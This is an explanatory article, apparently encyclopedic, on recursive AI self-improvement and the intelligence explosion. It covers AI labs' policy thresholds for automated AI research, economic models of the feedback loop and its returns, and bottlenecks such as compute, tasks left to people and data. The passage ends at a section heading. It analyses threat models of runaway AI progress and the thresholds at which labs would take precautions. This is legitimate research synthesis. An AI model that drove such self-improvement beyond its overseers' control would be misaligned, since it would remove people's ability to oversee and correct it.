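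Anthropic's acceleration clause requires AI's aggregate capabilities to improve twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The pace must also be twice the fastest Anthropic has seen, without such contributions, over at least three model generations. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

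The policy explains the doubling with an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of roughly 81-fold (9 × 9). This is a demanding standard for software, because if compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three years of ordinary software progress in one (3 × 3 × 3).

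Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not double the pace of AI progress, since experiments may have to wait for chips, for instance. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, and some readers thought this could mean researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress in capabilities.

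The clause sets a high bar for the pace of progress, but the cause only has to be plausible. It also allows Anthropic to act on a forecast. According to a company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. That determination is compatible with Favaro and Clark's "not there yet", because a company can expect doubled progress while its models still depend on people to choose the direction of research.

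OpenAI's Critical level combines two meanings of self-improvement. The framework describes it as a model "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)", which resembles Favaro and Clark's definition. But a model can also meet it through speed alone, by bringing about a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, at five times the 2024 pace. A step that took 20 weeks would then take four. A lab could conceivably reach that speed with people still making the main decisions.

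The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this pace test would come too late, after about three years' worth of progress, and that nobody could measure it, because the framework defines neither a "generational improvement" nor "several months". The second objection is stronger, and it affects the first, because how late the warning comes depends on what "several" means. At five times the old pace, three months contain 15 months of progress, and reaching three years' worth takes about seven months. The other route to Critical, a superhuman research agent, is supposed to give earlier warning, though recognising such an agent is also difficult.

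The post proposes a halt when AI systems reach a time horizon of two months, as measured by METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate, here 50%. This threshold is much more precise, but it is also hard to measure. Two months is more than 300 working hours, and Anthropic reported in June that METR was already near the limit of its existing tasks when testing a model that could manage at least 16 hours.

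Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 versions, also distinguished between accelerating AI progress and replacing the people who work on it. One level covered AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. Another covered AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. All three companies have therefore treated a sharp acceleration as a reason for precautions even if people remain involved.

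### Disputes over whether it has started

*What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Fortune, shows how easily the term's meanings get mixed. In it, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says developers have "already, for years, been using these models in supportive roles" to create the next ones, which he calls a kind of recursive self-improvement. Three months earlier, Favaro and Clark had said that recursive self-improvement had not yet been reached. In the same month as the article, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration".

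All three claims can be true because they describe different things. Thickstun describes a loop in which AI helps, Favaro and Clark describe a system that needs no help from people, and the economists describe a rate of progress that would keep rising with a fixed supply of people and chips. Favaro and Clark are unlikely to dispute the fact Thickstun describes, since their essay describes Claude writing much of the code at Anthropic.

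Whether new figures count as evidence of recursive self-improvement also depends on the definition. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a given task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. This is clearly recursive self-improvement under Ord's definition, but not under Favaro and Clark's, because of the supervision. If the term means self-sustaining acceleration, the figure doesn't settle the question, since a model can lead a quarter of the work without making the whole go much faster.

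Statements about the future are no clearer. Lermen reports that OpenAI has made recursive self-improvement its goal and projects full AI researchers by 2028. OpenAI could carry out that plan without meeting his strict standard for recursive self-improvement, because AI systems that do research are not rewriting themselves. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* describes plans to build an automated AI researcher while finding ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". Favaro and Clark's definition would exclude a loop that still needed those people.

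Some of the disagreement would remain, however, even if everyone used the same definitions. Thickstun thinks that efforts to have AI train and improve new AI systems have so far brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, replies in the same article that companies are now much closer to the bigger leaps. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work, because AI operates much faster than people.

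## How the feedback loop would speed up AI progress

If AI systems took over all the research at a frontier lab, progress would probably jump to a faster pace, because they work faster than people and the lab could run a great many of them. After that jump, the pace could hold steady, fall back or keep rising. Aguirre's claim requires it to keep rising, which would happen only if each improvement made the next one arrive sooner.

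### One turn of the loop

Imagine a lab whose AI systems can do all of its research and whose stock of chips stays the same. One turn of the loop might go like this:

1. The lab runs a million copies of its best model as researchers.
2. They test changes to the lab's algorithms, data and code, and find a way to run the model with half the computation.
3. The lab adopts the change, so the same chips now run two million copies.
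4. The two million copies look for the next improvement, which is harder to find because the easier one is gone.

If the copies instead found a better training method, the lab would use it to train a more capable successor and run a million copies of that. Chan and colleagues cover both cases with the idea of an effective workforce, which grows when AI researchers become more numerous, faster or better. The loop accelerates if the larger workforce finds the next improvement in less time than the smaller workforce took to find the last one, even though the next one is harder to find.

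In older feedback loops, such as using computers to design computer chips, the technology speeds up only part of the work. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because, as it replaces people in more of the research, each advance speeds up a larger share of that research.

They also ask readers to imagine the reverse, a lab with a tenth as many human researchers, or with researchers who work a tenth as fast. Progress there would probably slow dramatically, which makes it plausible that research labour matters a great deal. This is weaker evidence that adding labour would speed up progress, because cutting a team from ten researchers to one could do far more harm than expanding it to a hundred would do good.

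### Software, chip technology and chip production

In the example, AI improved only the software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes two further loops, one in which AI improves the chips and another in which it makes more of them.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each turn | Rough chance of accelerating by itself |
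|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at frontier labs | About three months to train a new model, much less for post-training | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make enough chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years to build new factories | 80% |

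Here "accelerating" means that each advance of a given size, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the one before. The percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, and Davidson and colleagues call them very rough.

Most of the delay in the chip technology loop comes from the time it takes to make new chips in large numbers. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but replacing the world's existing stock takes much longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has been doubling about every 12 months, which suggests that making as many chips as already exist would take about a year.

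The slower feedback loops are more likely to produce accelerating progress. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could weaken this effect. In chip technology, each doubling of research inputs has historically led to roughly five doublings in the computation a dollar buys. Those inputs include laboratories and equipment as well as researchers, so the return to research labour alone would be lower.

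Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the software work first, because it is entirely digital and labs have full access to their own data and working methods. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on specialist knowledge passed from master to apprentice. Automating chip production would also require advanced robots.

The loops would add to one another. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 50% with the software loop alone, 75% with chip technology added, and 90% with all three loops. A weak software loop therefore wouldn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though it would make a sudden one much less likely. In a scenario they find fairly plausible, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and a slower explosion follows years later as AI designs better chips and makes more of them.

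Most of the mathematical work concerns the software loop.

### How many AI researchers a lab could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce from the amount of text a lab's chips can generate. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

- OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, or ten trillion.
- On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated an average of about 5 × 10^5 tokens, or half a million, in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues count this as one researcher's working day.
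- Dividing the first number by the second gives 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers.

The estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million, allowing for an error of about ten times in either direction. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top human researchers would cost about as much to run as today's models. It also counts all the compute OpenAI has for running models, but less would be available for research if the company kept serving its customers. Half a million tokens is what models used when attempting a day's task, and they may need many more to do it as well as an expert. If an expert-level system needed 100 times as many tokens, and OpenAI gave research only a tenth of this compute, the estimate would fall to 20,000 researchers, which is still several times the present workforce.

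It is much less clear what 20 million AI researchers would achieve. Many might have the same ideas, and all of them would need compute for experiments.

The AI workforce could also grow very quickly. The price of running a model at a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. At those rates, a lab with a fixed budget could expand its AI workforce a hundredfold in between eight months and just over two years. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would take longer, because part of the price drop came from better hardware. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

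### The condition for acceleration

To find out whether such a workforce could keep accelerating progress, Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of a lab's software and E its effective research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

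The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much research speeds up when more researchers work at once. Doubling the workforce doubles the pace if λ is 1, while a lower λ means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

In an ordinary industry, E is the number of people employed. In a fully automated lab, it depends on A. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation leaves only one variable, with c as a constant:

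growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort, r, as λ/β, so the condition becomes r > 1.

Doubling the workforce multiplies the growth rate of software quality by 2^λ, and each doubling of software quality divides it by 2^β. After one extra doubling of the workforce, software quality can therefore double r times before the growth rate falls back to its earlier level. But each doubling of software quality also doubles the workforce. If r is above 1, the loop adds more researchers than are needed to maintain the growth rate, so growth accelerates.

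If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls. An r above 1 makes the doubling time shrink, unlike the k that Yudkowsky took from Fermi's pile, where a value above 1 produced exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which usually has a different value but is above 1 in exactly the same cases.

The weakest step is the assumption that E rises in proportion to A. The proportionality is exact when software progress reduces the compute needed to run models. When progress makes models more capable, estimating E requires a judgment about how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency, which lets the lab train a more capable model, is worth doubling the workforce, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

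Running more copies of an AI researcher can have a very different effect from making each one more capable. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) write that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world. Ord calls the efficiency version of the model a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

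*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and in its model an explosion occurs only if both are above 1. This condition is stricter than Chan and colleagues' assumptions, under which either kind of progress could drive an explosion alone. If the stricter model is right, a high r for efficiency is weak evidence for an explosion until researchers can also measure the returns to capability.

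### A case that accelerates and one that fades

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress takes to double training efficiency.

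| Doubling | Time it takes (months) | Total time (months) | Software quality compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 times |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 times |
| 6th | 1.1 | 15.1 | 64 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 times |
| All the rest | 1.6 altogether | About 19 | No finite value |

Progress becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings, or roughly 17 months. But by the same calculation, software would become infinitely good at about 19 months (4.5 divided by 0.24). That is impossible, so the equation must stop describing reality before then, and it doesn't show when. The tenfold speed-up comes less than two months before the 19-month mark, which is a reason not to rely on its exact date.

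The calculation is also conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace, as if handing the research to AI had no immediate effect. If 20 million AI researchers instead replaced 2,000 people overnight, the equation with λ at 1.40 would multiply the pace by about 400,000, and software quality would double every half minute. With λ at 0.75, it would still double about every three hours.

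Neither figure is credible. Ho and Whitfill explain that the equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, although experiments take time and some discoveries have to come in sequence. Economists developed the equation for whole economies, where research inputs and productivity grow by a few per cent a year.

A λ of 1.40 is doubtful because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and say that there is too little data to estimate the exponents separately, though they hope that their ratio, r, is more reliable. But the speed of the acceleration, and so the time a lab would have to prepare, depends on the difference between the exponents. Halving both, to 0.70 and 0.505, leaves r at 1.39, but each doubling then takes 87% as long as the last, and a tenfold speed-up takes about 32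 months.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses estimates for the whole economy, based on data from 1930 to 2015, of 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β. These give an r of about 0.31, which is below 1. If AI software followed the same pattern, AI would keep improving itself, but each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the second would take 14 months, the third almost four years and the fourth nearly twelve years.

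A great deal of progress is still possible if r is below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the same numbers to calculate what would happen if AI greatly increased the world's research effort over a decade. Productivity would be around 50 times higher, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. The extra effort in that calculation doesn't depend on the feedback loop, so for a while it can grow fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. Davidson and colleagues similarly accept that replacing human researchers with AI could cause an intelligence explosion even if progress didn't accelerate further afterwards.

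### Estimates of r

Estimating r requires measuring the growth of research effort and of software quality, both of which are hard to observe. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers to represent research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling, and compared it with existing estimates of how quickly software had improved in each field. Because they had only an average rate of improvement, without year-by-year data, they assumed steady progress. They then used Bayesian inference to estimate r, which starts with a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

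Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below 1. Davidson and colleagues rate the software loop's chance of accelerating at only about even because the earlier estimate they cite is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

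Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using OpenAI's spending and staff from late 2022. If progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They estimated that software efficiency tripled each year, while OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute accounted for roughly two-thirds of research spending, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight. The combined inputs therefore grew about 3.2-fold a year, which gives an r of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues made a similar calculation with slightly different data, in which software and inputs both tripled each year, and got exactly 1.

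An r this close to 1 is inconclusive. A more serious problem is that the OpenAI figures come from a period when compute and staff grew together, whereas in a software intelligence explosion the workforce grows while the number of chips stays the same. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research output, meaning that doubling the workforce alone does only a third as much as doubling both, Ho and Whitfill calculate that r should be a third as large. That would put all of their estimates below 1.

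The size of this correction depends on how easily research labour can substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at four labs, but two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. If research can't advance at all without more compute for experiments, no value of r is high enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

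Rising compute could also have inflated the original estimates. Labs improved their software while their compute was growing rapidly, and some of the improvements work well only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but relatively small gains when it uses little. Attributing such gains entirely to researchers overstates how productive their work would be with a fixed stock of chips.

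In a forum comment, Davidson suggests a related reason. Each increase in scale may have opened up a new set of easy discoveries, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scales to explore. He points to two estimates of how quickly software became more efficient at ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which measured progress towards a fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months. Since r is proportional to the speed of software progress, using the slower estimate would reduce an r of 1.4 to about 0.8.

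Other gaps in the data could make the estimates too low. Most estimates cover only pretraining and omit progress in post-training and in the tools that models use. Better models may also be worth more than the proportional assumption implies, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

Ideas borrowed from other fields have a similar effect. Language models use residual connections, a technique inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of language papers would omit that work. Measurements of a single company omit academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including academic research would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise r. But Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that academic ideas may be less useful to frontier labs if they don't work at a large scale.

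Published estimates of r for AI are also uncertain because they use training efficiency, while the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently models run. Researchers don't know whether the returns are similar for both kinds of efficiency. If they measured intelligence instead, r might be lower, because intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency.

Together, these corrections could put r above or below 1, and the compute correction could do so by itself. Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but they rely on estimates that leave out compute bottlenecks. With that correction included, the evidence is more evenly balanced.

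Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and should run experiments. A lab could give randomly chosen teams different compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. It could also test whether methods discovered on small models still work on large ones. Tests at frontier scale would be expensive because each needs as much compute as training a frontier model.

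Even a precise measurement of r would apply only to the conditions in which researchers made it. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

### Why the time per turn matters

In the equation, improvements flow into the workforce continuously, but real feedback loops work in rounds, and Ord shows that this changes the outcome. His example is a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of about that length. People barely notice the steps, and a smooth curve describes the noise well enough, but such a curve can be badly wrong when each round involves training a model for three months.

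Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it is always three months, a lab completes 40 rounds in a decade. Each round may improve the software enormously, but only by a finite amount, and 40 finite improvements add up to a finite total. Capability therefore cannot become infinite by any given date, however strong the feedback is. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, such as a day.

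A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. If the rounds last 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length still grows without limit, and there is no singularity. If each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example of ever-faster computers, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about endless steps.

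For a singularity to occur in Ord's model, the improvements must also add up to more than any fixed amount, but this condition is easy to meet. If the Zeno condition holds, adding one unit of capability per round is enough, and so are improvements that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the Zeno condition doesn't hold, no finite improvement per round is large enough. Whether there is a singularity therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly the rounds get shorter.

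The doubling time of AI capability can shrink towards zero even when the generation time, the length of each round of improvement, stays the same. If a lab completes one round every three months, and capability doubles in the first round, quadruples in the second and grows 16-fold in the third, the average doubling time falls from three months to six weeks to three weeks.

Chan and colleagues' worked case shows how much training time can matter. From the third doubling onwards, each doubling takes less than three months, the length of a long training run. Suppose the AI researchers improve only once every three months, when a new model is ready, and everything else stays the same.

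| Months after the start | Software quality, continuous feedback | Software quality, three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 | 13 times | 5 times |
| 18 | About 1,900 times | 18 times |
| 24 | No finite value | 107 times |

With three-month rounds, growth still accelerates, from 40% in the first round to about 170% in the eighth, and the resulting 107-fold improvement in two years would be extraordinary. But there is no longer a singularity, and by month 18 the two versions differ by a factor of about 100. The actual pace could fall between them, because some improvements, such as ways to run an existing model more cheaply, can reach the workforce in much less than three months.

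Ord thinks it "highly unlikely" that labs could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as an agent changing the program that manages its tools, but their gains would probably soon run out. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. AI may shorten all of these, but each probably has some minimum length.

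If so, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. Progress starts at the exponential pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again but at a much faster rate, assuming that each round improves the software by a constant percentage. Finally, growth slows as AI approaches some upper limit. Under this account, a model like Chan and colleagues' could fit the second phase well but be wrong about the later phases.

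An estimate of r based on a few years of returns therefore can't confirm or rule out a singularity, which depends on how the feedback loop behaves over its whole course. Ord still counts high returns as some evidence, but he would also want to know how the returns are changing and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require frontier labs to report their current generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

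## What could slow or stop the feedback loop

Estimates of r describe how progress responds to extra research labour, which an automated lab would have in abundance. Research needs other things too, and the loop may stall if one of them doesn't grow along with the workforce. An input or step that holds back the whole process is called a bottleneck. The main candidates are compute for experiments, tasks that AI can't do, data to learn from, and processes that take time. Researchers have tried to estimate how much the first two would limit progress, but their estimates are shaky. They know something about the limits on data and time, such as how long a training run lasts, but almost nothing about how much these would slow an automated lab.

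### Compute for experiments

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. It adds AI researchers until it has the equivalent of 1,000 people, but it buys no more chips. If every idea needs an experiment of a fixed size to test whether it works, the lab still completes only 100 experiments a month, and the extra labour doesn't speed up its research.

That is the extreme case, and in practice extra researchers might choose their experiments better, design smaller ones or learn more from each result. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how well one input can replace another. In the lab above, σ is zero. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra labour helps, but only up to a ceiling set by the chips. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. The table applies the standard formula to a lab where labour and compute start out equally important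 and the chips stay the same.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 1,000 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | About 320,000 times |

With ten times the labour, the rows are fairly close together. An intelligence explosion depends on the last column, because the loop keeps adding labour. With σ below 1, research effort soon reaches its ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if new ideas get easier to find as the software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI.

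Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how labs respond to prices. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A lab that can easily substitute compute for researchers should respond by using much more compute per employee, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises when the relative price of labour rises by 1%. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, they found a σ of 2.58, which would mean that compute is no barrier to an intelligence explosion.

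Whitfill and Wu also considered that experiments may have to grow with frontier models to reveal anything useful about them. If so, a lab with ten times the compute and models ten times as large can run no more of these experiments than before. When they counted experiments of near-frontier size instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of compute. Better algorithms don't let the lab run more of these experiments, because they make experiments and frontier training more efficient by the same factor.

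Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research compute came from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The second estimate therefore assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab can run has never changed, and they warn that its result could be badly wrong. The first estimate has better data, but taking the size of training runs into account completely changes its answer, which shouldn't happen if the estimate is correct.

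The first result is also a little less robust than the paper suggests. The paper describes the results of all its robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but a different method of calculating compute prices lowers σ to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1.

The paper is therefore more useful for its question about whether experiments have to grow with frontier models than for either number. Chan and colleagues see evidence both ways. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at frontier scale, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small models to much larger ones.

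Extrapolating well from small experiments isn't enough to remove the bottleneck. A lab that can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many, but it gets that gain only once. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, or find improvements that need no experiments at all. Chan and colleagues think both are possible, but nobody has shown how far either can go.

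New chips would also relieve the shortage. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more compute. This loop would eventually contribute to an intelligence explosion, but only as fast as people could invest and build factories.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

If AI makes half of a lab's work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, a project that took ten hours now takes half an hour for the first part and five hours for the second. That is only about 1.8 times faster overall. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take five hours, so the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of 2.

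This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor S, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, considers science as a whole, where AI mostly speeds up the thinking but much of the time goes on other things, such as peer review. Making 40% of the work 90 times faster would speed up the whole process by only about 65%. He admits the analysis is simplistic.

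Under this formula, each additional percentage point of automation raises the limit on the speedup by more than the one before. Automating 90% of the work raises the limit to 10, and automating 99% raises it to 100. A lab could therefore automate most of its research and see only a modest acceleration, then automate a little more and see a very large one.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the lab needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. A real lab would do more of whatever had become cheap. If AI could write experiment code for almost nothing but couldn't decide which experiments were worth running, the lab might try ten mediocre ideas where it used to choose one good one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has a more general formula for the most that research can speed up, however many AI researchers the lab has:

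limit = (1 / share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how well research tasks can replace one another. When σ is 0, the formula gives the same limits as Amdahl's law. The paper's preferred value is 0.61, which comes from an existing model of AI and economic growth. With that value, the limit is about 6 instead of 2 when half the tasks are automated, and about 370 instead of 10 when 90% are. The size of this bottleneck therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well for AI research. The paper gives a range of 0 to 0.83.

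In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Forecasts that leave out bottlenecks can be badly wrong.

One reply is that the share of work left to people will keep shrinking. If it falls from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law rises from 10 to 20 to 40 times. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation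 based on trends in AI progress, software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5% automated, and a mathematical singularity follows within six years.

That simulation assumes the difficult part, the full automation of software research. The result about bottlenecks gives a condition but doesn't establish whether it holds in reality. Chan and colleagues say that data are lacking on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow the rest.

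*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* tries to fill part of this gap using METR's time horizons. It ranks research tasks by how long they take a skilled person and assumes that an AI system can do every task up to its time horizon and none that are longer. It uses the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks to estimate how work is spread between short tasks and long ones. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people.

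In this model, the returns on capability and efficiency must both exceed 1. The return on capability has a central estimate of 3.45, even after excluding the part of the trend in time horizons that came from extra compute. The return on efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can run, is only 1.07. When the paper varied its inputs at random across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, though it warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases.

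On this evidence, hard-to-automate tasks are a smaller obstacle than a slow-growing AI workforce. But the evidence is thin, because it uses a few dozen tasks, mostly from software, to represent all AI research, and treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty. Choosing what a team should work on for the next six months may take only an afternoon, but could be one of the last things AI learns to do well. The calculation also leaves out compute for training and experiments, so a favourable result wouldn't rule out the bottleneck that worries Whitfill and Wu.

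Many economists are sceptical because economies have automated tasks for a long time without explosive growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied this history in the United States. At the level of individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people. Automation therefore contributes to growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. The tasks people still do are the "weak links" of the paper's subtitle, and they limit total output much like the untouched half of the ten-hour project. This evidence covers the whole economy, but AI research is unusually digital and may have fewer weak links than, say, construction.

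### Data and feedback

Language models have learned mostly from human-written text, which is in limited supply. Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 forecast that the stock of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Demonstrations by human experts are also limited, because it is unclear what an expert could usefully demonstrate to a system that is already better at the task.

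Labs have partly got round this with reinforcement learning, which works best in fields with quick automatic checks, such as programming and mathematics. About 10,000 one-minute checks can run one after another in the time a single week-long biology experiment takes.

In the conference slides *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, the economist Oettl (2026) distinguishes fields by whether they need physical tests. Drug discovery and chip making both do, while almost every stage of software development happens on computers, so AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times.

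AI research mostly produces results that are easy to measure, which is why Chan and colleagues expect data to hold it back less than other fields. But some improvements to AI systems are hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI will become extremely good at particular kinds of optimisation while other kinds of algorithmic improvement stay out of reach. The feedback loop could then stall once the easily measured improvements run out.

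The feedback loop could also continue but improve AI unevenly. Ord doubts that current methods would succeed, even with unlimited compute, on tasks where there is no clean way to rate an answer, and thinks performance on them might level off. Efficiency could then improve enormously while AI systems remained worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish the "narrow" capabilities AI needs to improve its own algorithms from the "broad" ones that most of the economy depends on. A shortage of data and feedback may therefore be more likely to limit which abilities an intelligence explosion improves than to prevent one.

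Researchers also disagree about how scarce data is. Cunningham and colleagues report that some expect a lack of high-quality data to hold back capabilities, while others argue that most algorithmic progress has come from getting more out of the same data. If the second group is right, software progress relieves the shortage.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives a more pessimistic model of automation that depends on data. Even where AI eventually takes over every task in the economy, the share left to people shrinks as a power law in time. For instance, it might fall from 50% in year 2 to 25% in year 4, 12.5% in year 8 and about 6% in year 16, with each halving taking twice as long as the one before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes a much faster decline, in which the human share shrinks at a steady percentage rate for as long as the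 trend in time horizons continues.

Both are assumptions or theoretical results, and a few years of data from inside the labs could show which is right. Even in the slow version, Farboodi and colleagues find explosive economic growth once they allow the stock of capital to grow.

### Training runs and other waiting time

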